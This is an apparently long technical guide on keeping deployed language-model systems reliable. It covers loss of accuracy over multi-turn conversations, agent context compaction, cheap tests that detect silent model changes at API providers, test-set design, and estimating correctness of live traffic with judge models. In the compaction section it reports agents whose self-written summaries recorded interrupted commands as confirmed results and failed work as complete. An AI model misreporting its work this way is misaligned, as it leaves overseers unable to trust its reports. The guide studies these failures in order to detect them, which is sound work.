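Splitting the instructions across several messages lowered scores by an average of 39% for 15 models on six kinds of task. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their original score, so the splitting had not lost any important information. When Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times, the score at the 90th percentile fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, and not to lost capability.

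The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. This seems to conflict with the Qwen3 result, but the tasks differ. In the running-total task the model has every fact it needs, so a fresh calculation avoids the old error. When facts are missing, a model that reasons at length has more chances to invent them. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

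Repeating the facts only partly helped. When the user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored with the complete instruction. The model's earlier replies were still in the context, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested this by removing the model's earlier replies from the conversation. The first of two studies used 48 school-level maths problems, each split in the same way into four to nine messages. The model saw the user's messages in both conditions, but its own earlier replies in only one.

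| Model | Correct with its own replies | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 89.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3% | 35.4% |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance, but the other two are probably too large for that. Across the three models, only the version without replies succeeded in 34 cases, and only the version with them succeeded in five. Mistral-7B had said at each turn that it needed more information, and when those replies were included, it tended to fail by saying so again after it had received the last fact.

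### A hundred turns of record-keeping

Şenol's second study tracked the loss over much longer conversations. Each model went through 30 dialogues of 100 turns about a budget, warehouse stock, laboratory liquids or project milestones. At every turn the user reported events, such as a delivery or a correction, and asked a question about the current state. A program computed the exact answer. Şenol set the difficulty separately for each model and included some dialogues in which the questions stayed easy throughout.

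In one condition the model saw the full history. In the other it saw the new message and the solver's short summary of the state so far.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Solver's summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

The collapse also occurred in the dialogues that stayed easy, so harder questions do not explain it. In those dialogues, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary.

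But the second study does not show that the models' own errors caused the whole fall, because the solver's summary already accounted for the earlier turns. At turn 50, a model with the full history may have to work through all fifty turns, while a model with the summary has to process only the latest one. Şenol acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of transcript length, the number of updates and accumulated errors. Unlike the first study, it had no condition that removed only the model's replies and kept the user's messages.

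The summary was also always correct, which a model-written summary would not be. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and both studies used tasks with exact answers. A newer model, Gemma 4 31B, did too well on even the hardest questions to fit the design, so a fair test of stronger models would need harder questions.

### Why the warning signals stayed quiet

A company running such a system would not have the solver's answers, so it would have to rely on label-free metrics, which are quality signals that a monitor can compute without knowing the right answer. Şenol tested three. Consistency measures how often answers sampled from the same context agree. Coherence measures how well a reply's reasoning avoids contradictions between consecutive steps. Stability measures how similar the wording of the sampled replies is.

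With the full history, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Over the same period, stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98, while coherence slipped by just 0.07, to 0.47. The drop in consistency was larger, from 0.79 to 0.64, but most of the accuracy loss came long before it. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved.

For example, a warehouse holds 120 crates and 40 more arrive, but the model adds wrongly and replies that there are 150. The user then reports that 30 have left. A model that continues from its own total will answer 120 instead of 130. If the monitor samples the answer five times, it may well get 120 each time, which would make consistency perfect. Coherence is high because subtracting 30 from 150 contradicts nothing, and stability stays high because the replies follow the pattern of the earlier ones. All three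 metrics measure how replies relate to one another, and none checks the total against the number of crates in the warehouse.

Şenol also tried automatic alarms on these signals. Under full history, the alarms that did not use accuracy caught at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns. An alarm needs a period of normal behaviour to compare against, and here the decline began at the first turn. Şenol also developed a coherence rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it to the other two models with the solver's summary in place. For these two models respectively, the rule gave a signal in 11 and 16 of the 18 dialogues whose difficulty changed, and in 6 and 3 of the 12 whose difficulty did not. One conversation is a small sample for detecting anything but a very large fall.

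The evidence on consistency and stability over 100 turns comes from GPT-4o-mini alone, because only that model had the full set of repeated samples. In the shorter maths study, which covered three models, none of the three metrics was detectably linked to failure at the end.

### Stronger models

The effect is smaller in newer models but persists. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated its test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

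*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent systems with the same kind of split instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. Grok had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so a good result on a single-message test does not guarantee a good result in conversation. The researchers limited replies to 1,000 tokens, which may have held back models that do better with long reasoning.

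They then replayed finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On the tasks they could mark simply right or wrong, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, raising the overall success rate from 69% to 75%. Some of those changes would have happened on any rerun, since the models did not always give the same result twice. Removing replies helped a good deal when the model had to issue commands to other software, but it did harm when the model was writing code, perhaps because its earlier replies contained work it still needed.

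In a smaller sample, Li and colleagues repeated the neutral word to match the length of the original replies. The benefit was almost identical to that of the short version, so the content of the replies mattered more than their length.

A model's earlier replies can also spoil its later ones in real conversations. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) to look for such cases. It flagged 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. In a typical case, a user asked for code using one method of grouping data and then for a different method, and the model kept a setting that belonged only to the first. All 96 flagged cases in the three most common categories disappeared when the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. A few were probably false alarms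 that would have disappeared on any rerun, but that is unlikely to explain all 96.

The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-5.6 Luna, and most of the test tasks are much shorter than the tasks people now give to agents.

### How a summary can turn a guess into a fact

When a long task outgrows the context window, the system usually summarises the earlier context, a step called compaction. OpenAI linked this step to worse results in long Codex sessions. Compaction can remove old mistakes, but it can also keep a mistake and discard the evidence that would have exposed it.

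*Slipstream* (2026) gives examples of agents misled by summaries. An agent looking for a person had partly verified the correct candidate, Tom. The summary listed only two other names as awaiting verification, so the agent never went back to Tom. Another agent had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. Its summary included an instruction to remove a function "from everywhere". The agent did so, and the code broke.

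The agent cannot tell which entries in a summary came from the outside world and which the model inferred while writing it. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in earlier output, three were contradicted by it, and only four were supported. These figures cover only failed runs, so they do not show how often an unsupported entry leads to failure. The runs also came from only ten scenarios.

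Tamba's *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes how compaction produced false results in Claude Code. A long-running command printed some progress before the system stopped it for taking too long. The compaction summary recorded the partial output as a confirmed result, and later sessions accepted it without checking. Vaughan's guide for Codex users, also titled *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, adds that in one case the summary listed two rounds of work as complete, while the output file contained eleven error messages and no successful entries. A session using Opus 4.6 inherited one such claim from a session using Opus 4.7, so changing the model or starting again would not have removed it. Tamba documents four instances from 48 hours of one person's work and does not estimate how common they are.

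The same thing can happen with any long-term memory that a model writes for itself. Once the model has recorded that a job is finished, it has no particular reason to run the job again in a later session.

Compaction is not always harmful. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods on long tasks with four strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. No method consistently beat the default, in which the model writes its own summary. Even saving the full history to a file did not reliably help. Much of the work in those benchmarks is presumably stored in files that survive compaction. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark by 6.4 points. But among agents that tended to stop too early, it increased the share of long, repetitive runs from 11% to 23%.

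### Full history, a summary or a separate record

A deployer can give an agent its full history, a summary, or a record that ordinary software keeps outside the conversation. Suppose the user in the stock example now corrects the number of crates that arrived from 40 to 35, so the right total is 125.

| Method | What the model receives with the correction | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | All the messages, and its own totals of 150 and 120 | 115 if it continues from its last total, 125 if it starts again from the messages |
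| Its own summary | "The warehouse holds 120 crates" | 115, with no way to discover the mistake |
| Separate record | Entries of 120, +40 and −30, and a computed total of 130 | 125, once the model adds an entry of −5 |

In the last case, the model turns each message into an entry and a program adds the entries up. The model can still get an entry wrong. For example, if it records the correction as a new delivery of 35, the total becomes 165. But if the program stores each entry with the message it came from, somebody can find the wrong entry, and fixing it also fixes every later total.

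This arrangement suits anything with a definite state, such as stock, budgets, bookings or a list of finished jobs. By turn 100, Şenol's summaries had also cut the prompt from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The gain in accuracy would probably be smaller in practice, because the solver in that study never misread a message.

The model should add entries to the record rather than rewrite it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to make a series of edits and then reverse them, for example by splitting a set of accounts into separate files and merging them again. Each edit took place in a new session, so errors could carry over only through the document. After 20 edits, three of the strongest models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 out of 100 after two edits but 71.5 after twenty,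 which is too low for a company's accounts. GPT-4o scored 14.7 after twenty. About 80% of the damage came from occasional large losses, so someone who spot-checked the document after an ordinary edit could easily find nothing wrong. Most models handled Python code without loss.

Much of what an agent learns does not fit into a ledger. A research agent needs a record of why it rejected a source, and a coding agent needs one of why it chose a design. Claude Code became forgetful in spring 2026 when a bug deleted its earlier reasoning. A summary is often good enough here. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a single sentence often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. Given Tamba's cases, it would be sensible for the harness to attach the source of each claim and to record whether a command finished, rather than rely on the model's account. Vaughan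 suggests a small script that replaces the output of a stopped command with a warning before the model sees it.

A separate record also lets the deployer check for errors by asking the same question twice, once with the full conversation and once with only the record, and looking into any case where the answers differ. Şenol proposes using these comparisons to detect the errors that the other signals missed, but has not yet tested this approach.

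## Testing the live system on a schedule

A deployer can run two kinds of test on a live system. A change test compares today's outputs with earlier ones and can show that the provider is now serving something different. Only a quality test, which compares outputs with known right answers, can show that the system has become worse. The cheapest change tests cost less than a dollar a year, so a deployer can run them every hour, but quality tests cost far more.

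### Detecting a change from a single token

Some services return the text along with log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities of the model's few most likely next tokens. A log-probability of −0.69 means 50%, and −2.30 means 10%. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 55%, the text will usually look the same, but the log-probability will change.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a test with five steps:

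1. Send the letter "x" and request a one-token reply with its log-probabilities. Do this $N$ times.
2. Collect another $N$ replies later.
3. For each token $i$ that appears in either batch, compute its mean log-probability in the earlier batch, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and in the later one, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. Services return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so if a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
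4. Average the differences over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. Pool the $2N$ replies, split them at random into two groups of $N$, and compute $S$ again. Repeat many times. The share of random splits with an $S$ at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose there are only two tokens. One token's mean moves from −0.90 to −1.30 and the other's from −1.60 to −1.50, so $S$ is (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give an $S$ of at least 0.25, the p-value is 0.003, and chance is a poor explanation for the change.

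Step 5, a permutation test, is necessary because log-probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything. A server handles several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips.

The researchers tried the method on 290 versions of five small open models, altered by slight fine-tuning, deleting some weights or adding noise. Their detection score is the probability that the measured distance between an altered model and the original is larger than the distance between the original and itself. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1.

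| Method | What it sends | Detection score (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter, for a one-token reply | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from MMLU | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, for 50-token replies | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Log-probability tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its lower price, since the intervals for the two methods overlap. Tracking also seemed better at finding small changes. It could detect the deletion of about a thousandth of a model's weights, while the algebra questions could detect a deletion only when it reached about a sixteenth. The $0.14 pays for only one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so collecting ten replies from a changed model takes ten hours.

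The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and flagged a difference only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at Fireworks and zero across 19 OpenAI endpoints. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same.

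No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one change was probably harmless. On a model served by Chutes, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to how the software splits text into tokens.

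The method needs log-probabilities, which only 164 of the 710 endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, users report that the company's reasoning models don't return them. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got them only after switching reasoning off, and lost them again when asking for output in a fixed format. A one-token test also can't detect a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that shortens replies.

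### Tests that need only text

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a test called B3IT for services that return only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. If the model gives tokens A and B raw scores $z_A$ and $z_B$, and the randomness setting, or temperature, is $T$, then

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(z_A - z_B)/T}.$$

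When two tokens, A and B, are tied, each appears in half the replies. If a tiny change to the model then puts A's logit 0.05 above B's, A's share at a temperature of 1 rises to 51%, which would take thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99%, and a handful of replies is enough.

B3IT finds such prompts by sending random short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This worked on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. Each later check needs only three replies to each of five prompts. On a wider range of altered models than in the earlier study, B3IT scored 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

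The researchers ran B3IT once a day on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog independently confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. B3IT's main inconvenience is that the tied prompts are specific to one model, so a deployer may have to search for new ones after each change.

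Stability Monitor avoids that search by sending the same prompts to every model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how it collects 800 very short replies every few hours, converts them into vectors and compares them with a baseline, adding up the evidence over time. In controlled trials it detected a new model version, a different serving engine and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a change at a provider called Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. DeepInfra's version of one Kimi model triggered an alert at nearly every check, and alerts are no longer useful on a service that variable.

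A deployer needs a trusted reference to detect that a service has been serving the wrong model since the first day, because comparing the service with its own past will not reveal this. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number or colour, in four languages. The models strongly favoured certain answers. For example, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time when asked in English for a number from 1 to 100. With all 40 prompts, a test based on these answers could be set to wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of impostors. The web page that Chinese users tried on GPT-6 Astra relied on the same tendencies.

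Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with five multiple-choice prompts. For four models they studied in detail, 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Changed settings could also cause a mismatch, even when the model was correct.

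A provider might send only some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) tests for this by looking for individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write, after allowing for differences in settings between honest providers. When 10% of 200 replies came from a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. It wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. But in one of the trials with long replies, it almost never detected a substitute that was the previous release of the same model. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use it on Claude or GPT-6.

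### Pinning a version

Many providers let customers pin a version by requesting a specific, often dated, model name instead of an alias that points to the newest model. Pinning is worth doing because the model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four releases or updates of the model behind "chat-latest" between May and August, and OpenAI changed the model again on 7 October. The company recommends other models for production use.

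Pinning a model version mainly fixes the weights, so other parts of the service can still change. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI changed its serving software to make GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said the weights were unchanged. On 13 March, it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and said some customers might see better results, though the model's name stayed the same. Default settings can also change, so deployers should set reasoning effort and similar options explicitly.

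Providers eventually retire pinned versions, and the Together AI case shows that an old name may then point to a new model. Testing tools can be retired too. In June, OpenAI announced that it would retire its Evals platform, so anyone who stored test history there had to move it. A deployer should keep the tasks, outputs and scores in its own files.

### Why a change is not necessarily a decline

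Change tests are so sensitive that many of their alarms will have no practical importance. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on the same hardware with six different serving engines. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3 30B's score varied by less than 0.1 points between engines, but a small DeepSeek model's score ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. Some changes helped. Qwen3 4B scored three points higher on GPQA with llama.cpp than with the reference software, although that is a difference of only six answers out of 198.

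A good change test might detect any of these switches, but a deployer could not use it to find out which one would give customers a fifth fewer right answers. Finding that out requires a fixed test set, a group of tasks with known answers that the deployer reruns unchanged.

### Choosing the tasks

Most test tasks should come from real use, in roughly the same proportions, with personal details removed. In a tax assistant's test set, for example, 40% of the questions might be about salaries and 25% about self-employment, to match its logs. The deployer should also add rare tasks where a mistake would do serious harm, and report those results separately so that they do not distort the average.

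Past failures are the other main source of test tasks. After the Claude Code bug of spring 2026, for example, an obvious addition would be a session in which the user pauses for more than an hour and then asks why the agent made an earlier edit. Each new task needs a fresh baseline from several runs made after the deployer chooses it. Otherwise, if the system passes a task 80% of the time and the deployer adds it because of one failure, the system will probably pass next time and seem to have improved.

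The set also needs a balance of correct answers. The 2023 test of GPT-4 used 500 numbers that were all prime, so its results could not distinguish doing the arithmetic from habitually answering "yes". A set of contracts that all contain an illegal clause would have the same flaw.

Tasks should be hard enough to leave room for a fall. A common model of test scores gives a system with ability $a$ a chance of $1/(1+e^{-(a-b)})$ of completing a task of difficulty $b$. If ability falls by 0.5 on this scale, the success rates change as follows:

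| Success rate before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.4% | 0.6 points |
| 95% | 92.0% | 3.0 points |
| 80% | 70.8% | 9.2 points |
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 points |

The same loss of ability lowers the success rate about 15 times as much on a task with an 80% success rate as on one with 99%. Real tasks won't follow this ratio exactly, but it explains why test results can look stable while users with difficult work notice a decline. A sensible mix would have most tasks at success rates between 50% and 90%. Tasks that the system never completes can't reveal a decline, but a few very easy ones are useful because a failure on them probably means something has broken outright.

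Average scores can hide a problem with one type of task. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which several Claude models kept handling database and login functions correctly, while results on structured-data tasks varied more. In one case, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of the required Python. A deployer who groups tasks by type, and by the harm a failure would do, is more likely to notice such problems.

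Where possible, a program should check the result, for example by running the code or comparing the final booking with the correct one. It should also record the number of steps, failed tool calls and unexpected characters. Anthropic's tests missed faults in 2025 partly because Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake and still reached the right answer.

### Repeated runs

A system will not always give the same answer to the same prompt, even with the temperature at zero. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts 20 or 30 times at that setting. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini, or about seven in 30, and 9% for a small Llama model. Both models are old. Nicholson also counted any difference in wording as a different answer, so these figures don't show how often a right answer became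 a wrong one.

One-word answers leave less room for rephrasing. In Bruckner's data, models at temperature zero repeated the same word for 90.4% of the prompts when the replies came from one provider, and for 84.5% when they came from several. Pape and colleagues sent one request at a time, and on three of their four benchmarks most engines gave identical scores on all 12 repetitions. Production servers handle many requests at once, so a deployer should expect more variation.

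Running each task only once gives a misleading picture of individual tasks. *Test Before You Deploy* describes a database function from Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that somebody had silently changed the infrastructure. Chance could also explain the result, because a task that passes 80% of the time has a 16% chance of passing one day and failing the next with no change at all. In a set of 50 such tasks, about eight will do so each day. Running each task three to five times and recording each result separately makes it possible to distinguish a task that has always been unreliable from one that used to pass every time.

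### Using the path that customers use

The tests should go through the same public address, app version, account type, tools and settings as customers' requests. They should also cover every combination of region, cloud company and service tier that the deployer can choose, because each may lead to different machines. OpenAI's newest tier for GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, offers global, US or European processing. A provider can also test each type of server directly, which would have exposed the older machines that weakened Codex.

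Each test run should start a new session, and the runs should be spread over the day. Sticky routing of the kind that affected Claude in 2025 tends to send a session's requests to the same server, so 50 tests in one session could all reach a healthy server and miss a faulty one.

Repeating a fixed test set also creates a risk that ordinary traffic does not. If any layer stores complete replies and sends them out again, the test will keep measuring the system as it was when those replies were stored. Bruckner looked for this in about 326,000 requests and found no sign of it. In 13.4% of them, the system reused a stored version of the processed prompt, which is harmless because the model still generates a new reply. Deployers should check their own caches too.

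### Keeping the set useful

After a model upgrade, the success rate on many tasks may rise to nearly 100%. The test set is then saturated, and a moderate decline in reasoning quality will barely change the results, as the table of success rates shows. The remedy is to add harder tasks and move most of the easy ones to a small set for quick checks.

Leakage is harder to see. If test tasks and their answers get into a later model's training data, that model may recall the answers without being any better at the work. This can't happen while a model's weights stay the same, so the time to look for it is after an upgrade. If the old version scored 80% on the existing tasks and 78% on newly written ones, and the new version scores 90% and 79%, most of the apparent improvement is probably recall. Answers can also leak into the agent's search index or notes, and engineers who keep adjusting the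 instructions until the tests pass produce much the same effect. Keeping the test set private helps, as does holding back some tasks from the people who write the instructions.

The set also goes out of date as laws, prices and software change. Each task should have a review date, and questions about changing facts should specify a date ("What was the allowance in March 2026?"). Customers' work changes too, so every few months the deployer should compare the set with a recent sample of requests and replace tasks that people no longer bring.

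Replacing tasks can make new scores impossible to compare with old ones unless the deployer runs both sets on the same system. Suppose the deployer swaps 30 of a set's 150 tasks for harder ones and runs both versions in the same week. The system scores 82% on the old set and 76% on the new one. If it scores 73% on the new set the next month, it has lost three points, not nine. It is best to number each version of the set, replace only part of it at a time, and avoid replacing tasks while investigating a possible decline. If the deployer has saved every output, it can correct a wrong answer key and rescore past results.

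### A sample schedule

A company with one main product might start with the schedule below. The numbers are illustrative, since the right sample sizes and alarm rules depend on how large a drop in reasoning quality the company needs to detect.

| When | What to run | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | A change test on each route, sent straight to the provider; six easy tasks through the product | A different model, new serving software, a broken tool | Whether harder work has suffered |
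| Every day | 60 tasks, three runs each, spread over all routes | A large fall overall | Small falls, and faults that need a long session |
| Every week | All 300 tasks, five runs each, including long sessions with an idle hour | Smaller falls, and falls in one type of task | Faults that start and end between tests |

The six easy tasks resemble a habit that one developer describes in *Prompt Regression Testing*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The habit is to pin a dated model and keep a "canary set" of five to eight typical inputs. Five to eight inputs are enough to catch a breakdown but far too few to measure a moderate decline.

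If an easy task costs 2 cents to run and the others average 20 cents, the whole schedule costs about $30,000 a year, nearly all of it for the daily and weekly tests. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, an independent project, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because of the cost, which was $5 a day. A small company could run the weekly set once a month and keep the hourly change test, which costs almost nothing.

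A change alarm should trigger the daily tasks immediately. If the scores hold, the deployer can record the date and carry on. If scores fall without a change alarm, the cause is most likely in the deployer's instructions, tools or data, because the hourly change test bypasses them.

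## Scoring live traffic when the right answer is unknown

A fixed test set can't detect a change in what customers ask. Suppose a tax assistant correctly answers 90% of questions about salaries and 60% of questions about self-employment. In January, self-employment accounts for 10% of questions, and the assistant answers 87% of all questions correctly. By April it accounts for 40%, and the success rate has dropped to 78%. On a test set that matches January's mix, the assistant will score 87% in both months. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends both offline tests, which catch known failures before release, and live monitoring, which can find new ones.

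Measuring April's figure requires grading live tasks, usually without knowing the right answers. The deployer needs a fair sample of those tasks and a signal of correctness whose error rate it can estimate.

### Choosing which tasks to grade

A random sample, in which every task has the same chance of selection, gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate. It should include tasks that the agent or the user abandoned. If the deployer samples only finished tasks and the agent starts crashing on difficult ones, the measured success rate may go up. Sampling whole tasks is also better than sampling single messages, because long sessions contain more messages and would otherwise be overrepresented.

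A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 2% of 10,000 weekly questions involve possible penalties, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. The deployer can instead grade 100 penalty questions and 200 others, then weight each group by its share of real traffic:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar y_h$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of live tasks in group $h$, $N$ is the total, and $\bar y_h$ is the share of the group's graded tasks that the assistant got right. If the assistant gets 70 of the 100 penalty questions right and 180 of the 200 others, the weighted success rate is 0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 90% = 89.6%. Pooling all 300 without weights would give 83.3%, which is too low because penalty questions make up a third of the sample but only 2% of the traffic.

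The deployer can use the same weights to tell a change in the questions from a change in the system. If it applies January's mix of questions to April's results for each kind, the tax assistant again scores 87%. Engineers would then know to improve the assistant's answers on self-employment instead of looking for a faulty release. Tasks that customers complained about are also worth reading, but they should stay out of the estimate.

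### Signals of correctness

The table ranks the available signals by how directly they show whether the work was right.

| Signal | Example | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable check | A program runs the agent's code or compares a booking with the request | Seconds | Covers only what a program can check |
| Later outcome | The tax office accepts a return; nobody reverts a code change | Days to months | Other things also affect the outcome |
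| Expert review | An accountant grades the answer | Days | Cost, and disagreement between experts |
| Judge model | Another model grades the answer | Minutes to hours | Systematic errors |
| Edits and retries | The user rewrites the answer or asks again | Minutes | Many possible reasons |
| Retention | The user comes back next week | Days to weeks | Even more possible reasons |

The order is only a guide, since an expert may notice a mistake that a weak software test misses. Label-free metrics, such as agreement among repeated answers, are even riskier on long tasks. In Şenol's long dialogues, these metrics barely changed while accuracy collapsed.

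User behaviour is easy to record but hard to interpret. People edit correct answers when they dislike the tone and leave wrong answers alone when they believe them. Anthropic warns that teams without systematic evaluations have to wait for complaints and can't distinguish real regressions from noise. A sudden rise in retries is a good reason to grade more tasks, but it doesn't measure how many answers are wrong.

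Later outcomes are more convincing, but recent results look too good because some failures haven't surfaced yet. Suppose engineers eventually revert 10% of an agent's code changes, and half of those reverts happen within a week. Changes made a week ago will appear 95% successful and much older ones 90%, even if the agent hasn't improved. The deployer should compare outcomes at the same age, for example by counting only reverts made within seven days of each change.

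Commey reports that human evaluation costs $1,000 or more per thousand answers, that a judge model costs $10 to $50, and that their scores typically have a correlation of 0.70 to 0.85. These are rough ranges from earlier literature. Agreement can be much lower on questions of taste. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences in about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. Some of that disagreement presumably reflects differences between people.

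Privacy limits which tasks anyone may read, and such limits slowed Anthropic's 2025 investigation. A deployer can run automatic checks and the judge inside the production system, then export only the scores. For human review, it can remove personal details, restrict access and delete the text after grading. If reviewers may read tasks only from customers who consented, the sample may not represent all customers. Comparing the judge's pass rates for customers who consented and those who didn't gives some idea of the difference.

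### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A judge's pass rate is a biased estimate of the success rate, because the judge fails some right answers and passes some wrong ones. To measure these errors, people grade a calibration set of answers and the judge grades the same ones. Let $r$ be the share of right answers that the judge passes, $f$ the share of wrong answers that it passes, and $\theta$ the true success rate. The observed pass rate is then

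$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}.$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

If a judge passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the system's true success rate is 80%, the judge passes 0.9 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of all answers. If the true rate falls to 70%, the judge passes 69%, so a 10-point decline looks like a 7-point one. Correcting for the judge's error rates recovers the true rate: (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.70.

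Now suppose the judge becomes more lenient at the same time and passes 30% of wrong answers.

| Situation | True success rate | Judge's pass rate | After the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| After it, same judge | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| After it, more lenient judge | 70% | 72% | 74% |

The old correction now misses four of the ten points. With the new value of $f$, the formula gives the right answer again: (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.70.

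The correction also makes the result less precise, because dividing by $r - f$ magnifies every error in the estimates. Lee and colleagues tested it on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined did better on that benchmark than using the same number of human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

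Prediction-powered inference, an alternative, starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{live}} - p_{\text{cal}})$$

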